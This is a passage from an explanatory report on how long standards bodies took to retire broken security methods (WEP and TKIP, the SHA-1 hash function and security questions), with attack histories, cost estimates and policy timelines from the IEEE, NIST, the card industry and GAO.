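WPA's encryption method was the Temporal Key Integrity Protocol (TKIP). Most existing equipment ran WEP in its chips, so TKIP's designers had to build around WEP rather than replace it. They mixed a new RC4 key for every packet, which stopped the attack by Fluhrer and colleagues. They also lengthened the 24-bit vector to a 48-bit counter, which would take about 21,000 years to run out at 417 packets a second.

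To detect forged packets, the IEEE 802.11 working group added a keyed check called Michael to TKIP, its interim replacement for WEP. Michael had to run on weak processors, so the group accepted a security level of only about 20 bits, which meant a forger would need about 524,000 (2^19) attempts on average. To slow the guessing, a network that detected a forgery had to change its keys, and it could do this only once a minute. At one attempt a minute, a successful forgery would take about a year on average.

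In November 2008 Martin Beck and Erik Tews found a way around this limit. Tews had also worked on the 2007 WEP attack. The attacker captures a short packet with mostly predictable contents, removes the last byte, guesses its value, adjusts the old WEP checksum to match and sends the packet on. If the guess is wrong, the checksum fails and the receiving device silently discards the packet. If the guess is right, the checksum passes but the Michael check fails, and the device reports the failure, which confirms the byte. The attacker waits a minute to avoid triggering a key change, then moves on to the next byte. Recovering twelve unknown bytes takes 12 to 15 minutes. The attacker can then calculate the Michael key and send a handful of forged packets.

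The first attack on TKIP was much less serious than WEP's failure, because it did not reveal the network's main key and worked only on networks with certain traffic-priority features. The IEEE deprecated TKIP in its 2012 edition of 802.11, a little over three years after that attack. In 2015 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens demonstrated a stronger attack that took about an hour and let them decrypt and forge any packet.

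Networks that had moved from WEP to TKIP, the interim fix, had to move again to the AES encryption in 802.11i. The Wi-Fi Alliance began certifying products for it, under the name WPA2, in September 2004. InternetNews' *802.11i Security Specification Finalized* warned that many networks might need new hardware, because AES required a dedicated chip. For owners of older equipment in 2003, however, the practical alternative to TKIP was usually WEP, which an eavesdropper could break in hours. No one published a practical attack on TKIP for more than five years.

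### Universities, shops and payment cards

Some advice outside the IEEE took longer to change. JANET, the network that connects British universities, had accepted WEP as a deterrent if administrators changed keys often and took a few other precautions. JANET's *WEP deprecated* (October 2006) dropped that position five years after the practical break, because a new attack by Bittau, Handley and Lackey could start from a single captured packet, so changing keys often no longer helped.

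The best-known WEP thefts were at TJX, the American owner of T.J. Maxx and Marshalls. In January 2007 TJX disclosed that intruders had got into its systems, and it later said they had been there since July 2005 and had stolen at least 45.7 million card numbers. Canada's privacy commissioner reported in September 2007 that the intruders had probably entered through the wireless networks of two American stores. TJX was still replacing WEP with WPA at the time of the break-in, and the commissioner found that it had taken too long.

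The IEEE had deprecated WEP 13 months before the TJX intrusion began, but the rules TJX had to follow when handling cards were more lenient. The September 2006 version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which card companies impose on shops by contract, still permitted WEP if a shop added another layer of encryption and changed its keys every three months. Seven months later, Tews and colleagues could recover a WEP key in under two minutes.

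The card industry revised the standard in October 2008, about 20 months after the TJX disclosure. The revision banned new WEP systems after 31 March 2009 and gave shops until 30 June 2010 to remove existing ones. Shops had many old tills and handheld scanners that could not run anything better, which helps explain the 21 months' notice.

| Milestone | Date | After Walker's warning (October 2000) | After the practical break (6 August 2001) | Document that fixes the date |
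|---|---|---|---|---|
| WPA announced | 31 October 2002 | 2 years | 1 year 3 months | Gartner |
| First WPA products certified | 29 April 2003 | 2 years 6 months | 1 year 9 months | Wi-Fi Alliance, 2003 announcement |
| WPA required for certification | September 2003 | 2 years 11 months | 2 years 1 month | Wi-Fi Alliance, 2004 announcement |
| WEP deprecated | 24 June 2004 | 3 years 8 months | 2 years 11 months | IEEE |
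| New WEP systems banned for card data | After 31 March 2009 | 8 years 5 months | 7 years 8 months | Card industry standard, version 1.2 |
| All WEP banned for card data | After 30 June 2010 | 9 years 8 months | 8 years 11 months | Card industry standard, version 1.2 |

WEP remained in use after the last of these dates because the card industry's rules did not apply to homes or to businesses that handled no card data. In 2019, nearly 18 years after WEP was broken in practice, Microsoft added a warning to Windows for people who connected to networks using WEP or TKIP.

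## SHA-1: a hash function retired in stages

SHA-1 is a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint of a file or message. NIST put it into a federal standard in 1995. In February 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu showed that two different messages with the same fingerprint were much easier to find than they should have been. This put digital signatures at risk but not most other uses of SHA-1, so NIST retired it one use at a time. It deprecated SHA-1 for signatures in January 2011, five years and 11 months after the attack, and banned new SHA-1 signatures from the start of 2014. It has announced a deadline of 31 December 2030 for the remaining uses.

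### What a hash function does

A hash function turns a message of any length into a fixed-length string of bits, called a hash. The same message always produces the same hash, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Programs can therefore compare hashes instead of whole files. *Announcing the first SHA1 collision* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) lists browser security, managing code repositories and detecting duplicate files among the uses of hash functions.

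A SHA-1 hash is 160 bits long. There are more possible messages than hashes, so some messages must share one. A hash function is secure if nobody can find them in practice, and there are two main ways to look:

- A *collision* is any pair of different messages with the same hash. The attacker is free to choose both messages.
- A *preimage* is a message that produces one particular hash, which the attacker did not choose.

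An attacker who tries messages at random needs about 2^160 attempts to find a preimage. A collision takes far fewer, because each new hash could match any of the earlier ones. The formula for repeated WEP vectors applies here too, with N = 2^160:

√(2N ln 2) ≈ 1.18 × 2^80

Finding a SHA-1 collision was supposed to take about 2^80 computations. An attack that needs fewer counts as a break of its collision resistance, even if nobody can afford to run it.

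### Why a collision threatens signatures

Signing a long document directly would be slow, so the signer's software computes the document's hash and signs that. The signature is therefore also valid for any other document with the same hash. Barker and Roginsky (2011), in *Transitions*, give the example of an attacker who prepares two purchase contracts with the same hash, persuades the victim to sign one and then claims that the victim signed the other.

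The attacker has to prepare both documents before anyone signs. NIST (2006) therefore identified the exposed cases as those in which one party writes a message and another signs it. Website certificates work this way, since a certification authority signs a statement that a key belongs to a site, and the applicant supplies much of the text. Netcraft's *NIST continues using SHA-1 algorithm after banning it* (2014) describes an attack in which the authority signs an ordinary certificate and the attacker moves the signature to a second certificate with the same hash, which makes its holder an authority too. The attacker could then issue certificates for any website. Authorities can make the attack harder by adding unpredictable digits to each certificate, because the attacker has to know the full text in advance.

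To alter a document that an honest person wrote and signed, an attacker has to make the new version match the existing hash, and nobody has published a practical way to do that for SHA-1. NIST therefore let agencies keep checking old SHA-1 signatures after it banned new ones. Barker and Roginsky still advised agencies to keep the signed documents in secure storage or to add a timestamp and a newer signature.

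SHA-1 also has uses in which a collision gives the attacker little or nothing. HMAC, which detects altered messages, mixes a secret key into the hash. An attacker without the key cannot compute the hashes, and so cannot independently search for collisions. The IETF's *Security Considerations for the SHA-0 and SHA-1 Message-Digest Algorithms*, published in March 2011, explains that an attacker would have to collect huge numbers of HMAC values from the victim. The best attack then known on HMAC with SHA-0, a predecessor of SHA-1 whose collision resistance had already failed, needed 2^84 of them to recover part of the key. Software also uses SHA-1 to derive several keys from one and to generate random numbers, and neither use depends on collision resistance.

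### What the attacks cost

SHA-1 cuts a message into blocks of 512 bits and processes them one after another. It keeps a running state of 160 bits, which starts from a fixed public value. For each block m_i it scrambles the state s_{i−1} in 80 steps, and then adds the old state to the result:

s_i = E(m_i, s_{i−1}) + s_{i−1}

The state after the last block is the hash. Wang, Yin and Yu looked for two messages whose differences would cancel out during this process. Their attack works in two stages:

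1. The attacker finds a pair of first blocks that leaves the two states differing by a small, known amount δ.
2. The attacker then finds a pair of second blocks for which the outputs of E differ by −δ. SHA-1 adds the old states, which differ by δ, and the total difference is zero.

*SHA-1 is a Shambles* (Leurent and Peyrin, January 2020) describes the breakthrough as a new way to handle the first 10 to 15 steps, which could turn any difference between the states into the pattern that the later steps needed. Wang, Yin and Yu estimated that the attack would take 2^69 computations, about one two-thousandth of 2^80. By April 2006, Wang's improvements had lowered the estimate to 2^63, but nobody had yet produced a collision.

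For a decade, the main evidence of the danger was a series of cost estimates. In 2012 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier put the price of an attack on rented computers at $2.77 million, falling to $700,000 by 2015 and $43,000 by 2021. Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin (2015), in *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, showed that these estimates were too high. In ten days on a cluster of 64 graphics cards, they found a collision in SHA-1's inner function, using a starting state of their own choosing. The real SHA-1 fixes the starting state, so this was not yet a collision for the full function. But because graphics cards proved much more economical than ordinary processors, the three researchers lowered their cost projections. The Register's headline, *Crypto cadre cloud-cracks SHA-1 with just $75k of compute cost* (2015), was premature, since the $75,000 was an estimate of what a full collision would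 cost.

The first full collision came 15 months later. *Finding collisions for SHA-1* (Karpman, 2018) dates it to 15 January 2017, and Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, announced it on 23 February under the name SHAttered. The computation took the equivalent of 6,500 years on one processor core and 100 years on one graphics card. It produced two PDF files with the same hash but different visible contents. Each file contained both sets of contents, and the files differed only in the colliding blocks near the beginning, which determined which set appeared on the screen.

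SHAttered required both files to begin in the same way, which limits what an attacker can do with it. In a *chosen-prefix* collision, the attacker starts with two different beginnings, P and P′, and computes endings M and M′ such that

H(P ‖ M) = H(P′ ‖ M′)

In a chosen-prefix collision, an attacker picks two different beginnings, such as certificates with different names, and finds endings that give both texts the same hash. Leurent and Peyrin produced the first one for SHA-1 in two months, using 900 rented gaming graphics cards. They paid $75,000, which included some wasted time and unusually high prices. The computation itself needed 107 card-years, or about $45,000 at $35 a month per card. An ordinary collision needed 27 card-years, or about $11,000. At the same rate, 2^80 computations would have cost about $4 billion.

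| Attack | Published | Computations | Hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | n/a | 2^80 | Never attempted | About $4 billion at 2020 rental prices |
| Wang, Yin and Yu | February 2005 | 2^69 | Never run | n/a |
| Collision in the inner function | October 2015 | 2^57.5 | 64 graphics cards for 10 days | n/a |
| SHAttered | February 2017 | 2^63.1 | 6,500 processor-years and 100 card-years | Google's own computers |
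| Cheaper ordinary collision | January 2020 | 2^61.6 | 27 card-years | $11,000 (estimate) |
| Chosen-prefix collision | January 2020 | 2^63.5 | 900 graphics cards for two months | $75,000 paid |

Leurent and Peyrin used their collision against PGP, an encryption system in which users sign one another's keys to confirm who owns them. They made two keys, one with a victim's name and one with the attacker's name and photograph, and gave the two identity certificates the same hash. Anyone who checked the attacker's identity and signed the key in the attacker's name would also unknowingly sign the key in the victim's name, which would let the attacker impersonate the victim.

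Gutmann (2020), in *Recent improvements on SHA-1 attacks*, disputed the conclusion that SHA-1 signatures offered virtually no security in practice, objecting that this was true only if the attacker had two months and tens of thousands of dollars. The objection is sound for encrypted connections, where two computers sign a record of their opening messages and a forger usually has only seconds to produce a collision. It matters much less for certificates and PGP keys, because the forger can finish the computation before asking anyone to sign.

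This report measures delay from February 2005, when the first break was published, and from February 2017, which it treats as the date of the practical break. The second date is debatable because few attackers could have afforded the SHAttered attack, and January 2020 would be a reasonable alternative.

### The warning from MD5

MD5, an older hash function of similar design with a 128-bit hash, foreshadowed what would happen to SHA-1. Researchers announced collisions in MD5 at a conference in August 2004. In December 2008 a group that included Marc Stevens, later a leader of the SHA-1 work, used a chosen-prefix collision to forge a certification authority's certificate. A commercial authority that still used MD5 had signed what looked like an ordinary website certificate, and the group moved the signature to a certificate that let them act as an authority.

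In March 2011 the IETF advised against using MD5 for signatures and anything else that requires collision resistance. That was six years and seven months after the collisions and two years and three months after the forged certificate authority. NIST had never approved MD5, so it had no standard to revise.

Some systems continued to use MD5 despite the advice. In 2012 researchers discovered Flame, espionage software that spread by posing as a Microsoft update. Its makers had exploited a Microsoft licensing service that still signed certificates with MD5, using a collision to forge a certificate in the company's name. With this history in mind, Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin urged browser makers and certification authorities in 2015 to drop SHA-1 before anyone forged signatures with it.

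### NIST's deadlines for signatures

NIST was already planning to retire SHA-1 when Wang, Yin and Yu attacked it. After the MD5 announcement, NIST (2004) told agencies that there was so far no reason to doubt SHA-1's security, but that it would phase the function out by 2010 because computers were getting faster.

Wang's attack on SHA-1 came in February 2005. NIST held a workshop on hash functions that autumn and issued a policy on 15 March 2006, 13 months after the attack. The policy, preserved on NIST's page on hash functions, told agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures and timestamps as soon as practical. It required them to use SHA-2, a newer family with longer hashes, after 2010. In April NIST accepted that Wang's attack was practical, even though nobody had yet produced a collision.

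The attack made the instruction more urgent but did not bring the deadline forward. In 2004 NIST had planned to phase out SHA-1 entirely by 2010, but in 2006 it allowed other uses (HMAC, key derivation and random number generation) to continue with no end date. This was sensible because the attack did not threaten those uses.

NIST said it was waiting until the end of 2010 to ban SHA-1 signatures because most systems in use could not yet check SHA-2 signatures, and it expected that many would not be able to for several more years. An agency that switched early would have produced signatures that others could not verify. NIST also decided to hold a public competition for an additional hash function, in case someone found a similar attack on SHA-2. The competition led to SHA-3, which NIST standardised in 2015.

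The 2010 deadline then slipped by three years. In January 2011 Barker and Roginsky's *Transitions*, the first edition of NIST's schedule for retiring cryptographic methods, deprecated SHA-1 for new signatures until the end of 2013 and disallowed it afterwards. Their reasons for the extension concerned the length of the signing key, not the hash function. Mathematicians had made slower progress than expected in breaking 1,024-bit keys, and some widely used protocols still required them.

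This reasoning did not apply to SHA-1, because attacks on it had improved since 2005. Barker and Roginsky acknowledged the attacks but wrote that they would treat SHA-1 as having its full 80 bits of strength "for the purpose of discussion". They did warn that signing certificates with SHA-1 was very risky and that agencies should avoid it as far as possible. Two months after the change, the IETF's document on SHA-1 still gave the end of 2010 as NIST's deadline.

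Meanwhile, SHA-1 stayed in its own standard, FIPS 180. NIST's *Announcing Draft FIPS Publication 180-3* dates from June 2007, more than two years after the attack, and the draft still listed SHA-1 among five approved functions. NIST published the final text in October 2008 and new editions in 2012 and 2015, all of which included SHA-1. The standard's list of functions did not show that SHA-1 was unfit for signatures, and readers had to find that information in the policy notes and the transition schedule.

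The ban took effect at the end of 2013, and NIST broke it within a month. Netcraft, a company that surveys websites, found that NIST's own site had a SHA-1 certificate that VeriSign had issued on 23 January 2014. NIST replaced it on 5 February, but another of its servers still had one when Netcraft updated its article that day. The US Navy, several bankruptcy courts and healthcare.gov, the government's health insurance site, also obtained new SHA-1 certificates that January. These agencies mostly bought certificates from commercial authorities, and NIST's rules did not bind those authorities.

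### What browser makers and certification authorities did

In February 2014, nine years after the attack and a month after NIST's ban, more than 98% of website certificates still used SHA-1, as did 92% of those issued that year. This changed only after a threat from companies whose software decides which certificates to trust.

In November 2013, Microsoft announced that Windows would stop accepting SHA-1 certificates for websites at the end of 2016. Netcraft expected this plan to force certificate authorities to adopt SHA-2. Only 1.86% of certificates used SHA-256, the most common member of the SHA-2 family, in February 2014, but that share had more than doubled in four months. Netcraft also counted over 256,000 SHA-1 certificates due to expire after the start of 2017, which their owners would need to replace early. Old software was a smaller obstacle, since a 2008 update had added SHA-2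 support to Windows XP.

In September 2014, Google announced that Chrome would show warnings on sites whose SHA-1 certificates were valid into 2017. This gave the owners of those sites a reason to replace their certificates immediately, more than two years before Microsoft's deadline.

The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules for certificates, barred authorities from issuing new SHA-1 website certificates from 1 January 2016. It set this date in Ballot 118, adopted in October 2014. SecurityWeek gives the date as 1 January 2017, probably because Microsoft had planned to reject existing SHA-1 certificates from then. The earlier date is consistent with a 2015 paper in which Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin argued against a proposal to extend issuance by a year, to the end of 2016. Voting on the proposal was due to close on 16 October 2015, but its supporters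 withdrew it after the paper appeared.

Browsers then began to refuse the certificates that remained. Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from public certificate authorities with version 56, at the end of January 2017. Mozilla had been phasing them out in Firefox and finished on 24 February, the day after Google announced the first collision. Microsoft's browsers followed in May.

Browser makers had largely removed SHA-1 from the web before a collision became public, and about three years before anyone produced a chosen-prefix collision, the kind that had allowed the MD5 forgery. No forged SHA-1 website certificate has come to light. This was a better outcome than with MD5, but it came 12 years after the first published break and depended on the attack still requiring a great deal of computation in the meantime.

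Programs other than browsers were slower to drop SHA-1. Leurent and Peyrin reported in 2020 that many email programs still accepted SHA-1 certificates and that people could still buy one from a trusted authority. About 3% of the million most popular websites used SHA-1 to sign the opening messages of a connection, as did about 17% of servers running SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Some developers acted once the two researchers contacted them. The current version of GnuPG, a widely used PGP program, began rejecting SHA-1 signatures on keys, while the older version still made them by default. The developers of OpenSSH, the main SSH program, announced that they would soon disable SHA-1 signatures.

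### The uses that remain

NIST's policy on the other uses hardly changed for 16 years. NIST described the permitted uses of SHA-1 in the same words in its notes of September 2012 and August 2015. In both notes, it told agencies that they "should stop" using SHA-1 for new signatures, even though the second note came 20 months after the ban.

When NIST (2022) opened a review of FIPS 180 in June 2022, it announced that it planned to remove SHA-1, citing Leurent and Peyrin's attack. On 15 December, NIST (2022) set 31 December 2030 as the end date for protecting new data with SHA-1, though it will still permit legacy use on older data. It promised that before the 2030 deadline it would publish a new edition of the standard without SHA-1, revise its transition schedule and plan the change for its validation programme.

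NIST enforces the 2030 deadline mainly through the validation programme. Any encryption product certified with SHA-1 as an approved algorithm will move to the historical list after that year. Chris Celi, a NIST computer scientist, said in the agency's news article on the plan that the federal government would not be allowed to buy such products. Manufacturers had eight years to submit new versions, and the queues for validation are one reason to start early.

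NIST has not published the new edition of the standard and, three years and nine months after deciding to revise it, appears not to have released even a first draft. In *Decision to Revise FIPS 180-4, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2023), dated 7 March, NIST confirmed that it would remove SHA-1 and noted that work on the text "has not yet begun". That decision is still the latest entry on the page for the current edition, NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015). NIST (2026) listed no draft of the new edition as open for comment on 22 April 2026, and its announcements from late June to 2 December included none. If the revision took 13 months from draft to final text, as HMAC's did, NIST could publish a draft as late as 2029 and still meet its deadline.

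The transition schedule is closer to completion but has also stalled. In their October 2024 draft, Barker and Roginsky proposed deprecating SHA-1 for all uses other than signatures through 2030 and disallowing it afterwards. The comment period closed on 4 December 2024, and two years later the document is still a draft. The final version of March 2019 remains in force, and under it these uses are acceptable. The revision lag for them is therefore still growing, although its start is hard to date because no one has shown that SHA-1 fails in HMAC or key derivation.

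| Milestone | Date | After the first published break (February 2005) | Relative to the first collision (February 2017) | Document that fixes the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official warning about signatures | 15 March 2006 | 1 year 1 month | 10 years 11 months before | NIST, policy on hash functions |
| Deprecated for new signatures | January 2011 | 5 years 11 months | 6 years 1 month before | Barker and Roginsky, first edition |
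| Last day for new signatures by federal agencies | 31 December 2013 | 8 years 10 months | 3 years 2 months before | Barker and Roginsky, first edition |
| Last day for new website certificates | 31 December 2015 | 10 years 10 months | 1 year 2 months before | CA/Browser Forum, Ballot 118 |
| Chrome rejects SHA-1 certificates | January 2017 | 11 years 11 months | 1 month before | Google, Chrome 56 |
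| Full retirement announced | 15 December 2022 | 17 years 10 months | 5 years 10 months after | NIST, transition plan |
| Last day for protecting new data (planned) | 31 December 2030 | 25 years 10 months | 13 years 10 months after | NIST, transition plan |

Barker and colleagues, in their paper on crypto agility (the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system around it), attribute the long transition to compatibility. Many protocols relied on SHA-1 signatures to identify the computers at each end of a connection, so NIST had to keep allowing them in some cases, including in TLS.

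Developers face a similar problem with data they have already stored. In *SHA1 removal due to new NIST requirements* (msirringhaus), a discussion among programmers who work on Mozilla's encryption library, one concern is that Firefox's password database uses SHA-1 to process the user's main password, so simply deleting SHA-1 would lock people out of old databases. Another developer replied that this use did not depend on SHA-1's security, and that the software could upgrade a database when its owner changed the password. Mozilla was also still signing browser extensions with SHA-1. The same developer expected the library to contain SHA-1 code even after 2031, just as it still contains code for MD5.

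## Security questions

A security question asks for a personal fact, such as the name of a first pet, on the theory that only the right person knows the answer. NIST first approved security questions in December 2011, three years and five months after a published study had shown how easily outsiders could answer them. By contrast, the IEEE adopted WEP, and NIST adopted SHA-1, before anyone had published an attack on either. NIST withdrew security questions in June 2017, a revision lag of eight years and 11 months from the study's publication.

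The name covers two practices, and those dates apply only to recovery questions:

- *Recovery questions* are for people who have forgotten a password. The account holder registers the answers in advance, and the website asks for them again later. NIST called them "pre-registered knowledge tokens".
- *Credit-file questions* help an agency check who a new applicant is. A credit bureau writes them from its records on that person, such as past addresses and loans, so the applicant never registers any answers. Officials call this knowledge-based verification.

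### Who could answer recovery questions

Haga and Zviran tested recovery questions as early as 1991. According to Rabkin's *Personal knowledge questions for fallback authentication* (2008), they asked people 20 personal questions, then asked their friends, relatives and partners the same questions. Romantic partners got 38% right with one guess each, half the rate of the people themselves. Banks were still asking half of the questions, almost word for word, in 2007.

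For Rabkin's study, volunteers with accounts at 20 banks, brokerages and card issuers went through the "forgotten password" procedure between November 2007 and February 2008. Fifteen of the sites asked security questions, and Rabkin collected just over 200 about personal history or tastes. An attacker could automatically find the answers to about 12% of these on a social network profile.

Other questions needed no research. At most of the institutions, at least a third of the questions had an answer that a stranger could guess more than 1% of the time. If a site picks its questions at random, one blind guess succeeds at least

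1/3 × 1% ≈ 0.3%

of the time. The banks allowed at least three guesses, which brings the figure to about 1%. An attacker with the user names and identity numbers of 10,000 customers could therefore expect to get past the questions on about 100 accounts. Rabkin cautioned that banks had other defences and knew of no publicised large-scale theft by this route.

A later analysis of real names gave almost the same figure. *Secret Questions* (Schneier, 2010) quotes Bonneau, Just and Matthews, who found that questions with a name as the answer gave at most 8 bits of security against an attacker with three guesses, unless they asked for a full name. Eight bits is equivalent to 256 equally likely answers, so three guesses open about 3/256 of accounts, or roughly one in 85 (the researchers gave one in 84).

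Later in 2008 an intruder got into the email account of Sarah Palin, then a candidate for US vice-president. According to Reeder and Schechter (2011), one of her security questions was where she had met her spouse, and the intruder worked out the answer, Wasilla High School, from public information. The attack broke the control in practice, on a real account at a major provider and without special equipment.

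Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009), in *It's no secret*, tested the security questions used by the four most popular webmail providers: AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. Acquaintances whom participants would not have trusted with their password guessed 17% of the participants' answers. Strangers could have guessed 13% within five tries by using the other participants' most popular answers, although this figure is probably too high for the general public because the participants lived in the same area. Participants forgot 20% of their own answers within six months.

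Reeder and Schechter concluded that no question in the study was secure and reliable enough to be used alone. Letting people write their own questions did not help, and one participant proposed "What color are my eyes?" One reason for the difficulty is that attackers can often research the answers to questions people reliably remember. Rabkin had already found this to be true of slightly over 70% of such questions, compared with 25% of the questions people were likely to forget.

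In the largest study, *Secrets, lies, and account recovery*, Bonneau, Bursztein and Caron (2015) analysed hundreds of millions of answers from Google's records and, according to their slides, about 11 million attempts to recover accounts in 2013. The answers were far easier to guess than passwords. They were even easier to guess than the distribution of surnames in the population would suggest, partly because many people had given false answers in predictable ways. In a survey, 37% of those who admitted giving false answers said they did so to make them harder to guess.

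This report counts the revision lag from July 2008, when Rabkin presented the bank study, because that study examined questions websites were using at the time. Counting from the 1991 test would make the lag about 26 years, but for 20 of those years NIST had not approved recovery questions.

### How NIST came to approve them

Special Publication 800-63 is NIST's guidance on logging in to government websites. Its early editions ranked logins on four levels, with Level 1 the weakest. In February 2004, Burr told officials that the draft did not cover authentication by personal knowledge (*NIST E-Authentication Guidance*, 2004). NIST published the first edition, *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Burr and Dodson, 2004), on 30 June. Route Fifty reported that NIST expected to deal later with "extensive knowledge of private but not secret information" (*NIST offers technical guidance for e-authentication*,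 2004).

The main weakness of security questions, that personal knowledge is "private but not actually secret", had been described in those words four years before Rabkin's study. Burr, Dodson and Polk (2006) repeated the phrase in their April update, explaining that this could make it hard to be confident of someone's identity. They let agencies use personal knowledge when registering people, but for logging in they recognised only passwords, one-time password devices, and cryptographic keys held in software or hardware.

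Recovery questions first appeared in the text in a draft of 20 February 2008. Burr, Dodson and colleagues (2008) added the pre-registered knowledge token, gave "What is your first pet's name?" as an example, and allowed this type of token on its own at Level 2. The draft kept the warning that personal knowledge was not secret, although it defined every token as containing a secret.

The final text took another three years and ten months. In that time, Rabkin; Schechter and colleagues; and Bonneau, Just and Matthews all published their findings, and the intruder got into Palin's email. NIST issued a further draft, by Burr and colleagues, in December 2008. The second edition, published in December 2011, still included the questions (Burr, Dodson and colleagues, 2011). According to NIST's *Change Log*, that edition updated the guideline to reflect current login technology. This probably explains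 why NIST kept the questions, since by then recovery questions were common on commercial websites.

The third edition, by Burr, Dodson and colleagues (2013), made substantive changes only to the chapter on registration, so security questions stayed in the guidance for another four years.

| Edition | Date | Recovery questions | Time from July 2008 | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 June 2004 | Not covered | 4 years 1 month before | Burr and Dodson |
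| First, updated | April 2006 | Not recognised | 2 years 3 months before | Burr, Dodson and Polk |
| Second | December 2011 | Recognised | 3 years 5 months after | Burr and colleagues, 2011 |
| Third | August 2013 | Recognised | 5 years 1 month after | Burr and colleagues, 2013 |
| Fourth | June 2017 | Withdrawn | 8 years 11 months after | NIST, change log |
| Fifth | 2025 | Not restored | About 17 years after | NIST, change log |

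NIST approved recovery questions for five and a half years, all after they had been broken in practice. It withdrew approval in 2017 without first deprecating them.

### Why NIST withdrew them

Two of the three reasons NIST's *Authenticators and Verifiers* gives for the withdrawal are that the answers are often private but not secret, and that people give the same answers to many websites, so a theft from one site exposes their accounts at others. NIST staff had been making the first point in writing since 2004.

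The third reason is that a website often has to store recovery answers in readable form to accept variations in wording. A site should keep only a hash of each password, so that a thief who copies the database does not get the passwords themselves. It can hash whatever the user types and compare the results. This works badly for recovery answers because people remember the fact but not the wording. Someone who registered "Central High" may later type "Central High School", and the hashes will not match.

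Security questions had already caused harm by the time NIST acted. *Analyzing 4 Million Real-World Personal Knowledge Questions* (2015) examined 3.9 million readable answers leaked from a dating website and confirmed earlier findings that such answers are easy to guess.

In its change log, NIST described recovery questions as a special case of "(often very weak) passwords". It also banned password hints, partly because websites might have used them to bring the questions back.

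### How credit-file questions work and fail

Credit-file questions have a different weakness, because the applicant does not choose the answers and cannot change them. The Government Accountability Office (2019), in *Data Protection*, describes the procedure. (GAO audits federal agencies for Congress.)

1. The applicant gives a name, address, date of birth and often a Social Security number.
2. A credit bureau finds the matching file and sends the agency's website multiple-choice questions, typically about lenders, mortgages, credit cards or past addresses.
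3. The website passes the applicant's choices back to the bureau, which compares them with the file.
4. If enough are right, the agency treats the applicant as the person in the file.

Each agency decides how many questions to ask and how many the applicant must get right. If it asks n questions and requires k correct answers, an impostor with a chance p of getting each one right will pass with probability

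P = Σ_{j=k}^{n} C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^{n−j}

If an agency asks four questions with five options each and requires three correct answers, someone guessing blindly (p = 1/5) passes 2.7% of the time. An impostor who can rule out three of the five options on each question (p = 1/2) passes 31% of the time.

Rabkin mentioned this practice in 2008 as a separate technique. Its security depended on the credit bureau being much better than an attacker at finding personal records. Rabkin thought this assumption was hard to check and likely to become less true over time.

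In May 2015 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, announced that criminals had used Get Transcript, its service for downloading past tax records, to reach the accounts of about 100,000 people. The criminals had passed the identity checks, including the security questions, using personal details obtained elsewhere. The IRS later raised the number of people affected to more than 700,000. It told GAO that it stopped using credit-file questions in 2016, before NIST published its new edition.

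NIST effectively banned credit-file questions for sensitive services in June 2017, two years and one month after the IRS announcement. According to GAO, NIST did so because attackers could easily discover many of the answers, each question had few possible responses, and users found the questions frustrating and made mistakes. The new edition allowed knowledge questions only to link a person to a single piece of evidence when strong proof of identity was unnecessary.

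Later in 2017, the credit bureau Equifax announced that intruders had taken the records of at least 145.5 million people, including names, Social Security numbers, birth dates and addresses. NIST had already made its decision, but the breach made security questions harder for agencies to defend.

### Why agencies kept asking

The Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to follow new NIST guidance within a year, so the deadline for this change was June 2018. In May 2019, GAO reported that only two of the six agencies it examined, all with large public websites, had stopped using credit-file questions.

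| Agency and service | Position in May 2019 | Main obstacles it cited | Later response to GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration, Login.gov | Stopped | n/a | n/a |
| IRS, Get Transcript | Stopped | n/a | n/a |
| Veterans Affairs, benefits websites | Used for some applicants | Relied on a Defense Department login it did not control | Plan with milestones |
| Social Security Administration, My Social Security | Used, but hoped to stop in fiscal year 2020 | No alternative that the whole public could use | Plan with milestones |
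| Postal Service, Informed Delivery | Used, but intended to reduce or stop | Cost, coverage and burden on customers | Replaced the questions |
| Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), HealthCare.gov | Used, with no plan to stop | Applicants without mobile phones, distance from offices, cost and user preference | Plan, October 2023 |

CMS made the strongest case for keeping the questions. Its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), argued that a ban was not feasible without workable alternatives. Mobile phone checks would not work for applicants without a mobile phone, and people in rural areas might have to travel a long way to prove their identity in person. In a CMS user study, people also preferred the questions to any available alternative.

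GAO replied that several alternatives existed, including codes sent by post, and that NIST did not accept lower cost as a reason to keep the questions. The preference study is weak evidence, since users cannot easily judge how often an impostor would pass. But the objection about access was reasonable. NIST had described the evidence an applicant should present, such as a document with a photograph, without explaining how agencies should check it remotely or what to do for people without suitable phones. The agencies' objections in GAO's report concern phones, distance and cost. None concerns applicants without identity documents, although the new rules relied heavily on documents.

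Officials at CMS, Social Security and the Postal Service said the lack of practical direction from NIST had slowed them down. NIST officials told GAO that the guidance was comprehensive and that agencies should use their own judgement. Some agencies had meanwhile added safeguards. Social Security, for example, limited the time and number of attempts, and sent a confirmation code by email or text message. NIST did not accept that such codes made up for the weakness of the questions.

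GAO made six recommendations. It asked the four remaining agencies to plan how to stop using the questions, NIST to write practical guidance on alternatives, and OMB to require agencies to report their progress. Five of the six recipients agreed or took no position. HHS, responding for CMS, rejected its recommendation.

GAO has since closed all six recommendations as implemented. NIST issued the extra guidance, and OMB's updated policy, which GAO received in January 2020, requires annual reports on agencies' objectives for improving identity checks. The Postal Service introduced a method that does not rely on personal knowledge. HHS changed its position and sent GAO a plan in October 2023, six years and four months after NIST's ban. GAO counted the recommendations to CMS, Social Security and Veterans Affairs as implemented once each agency had produced a plan to move away from the questions,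 whether or not it had stopped asking them.

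## One-time codes sent by text message

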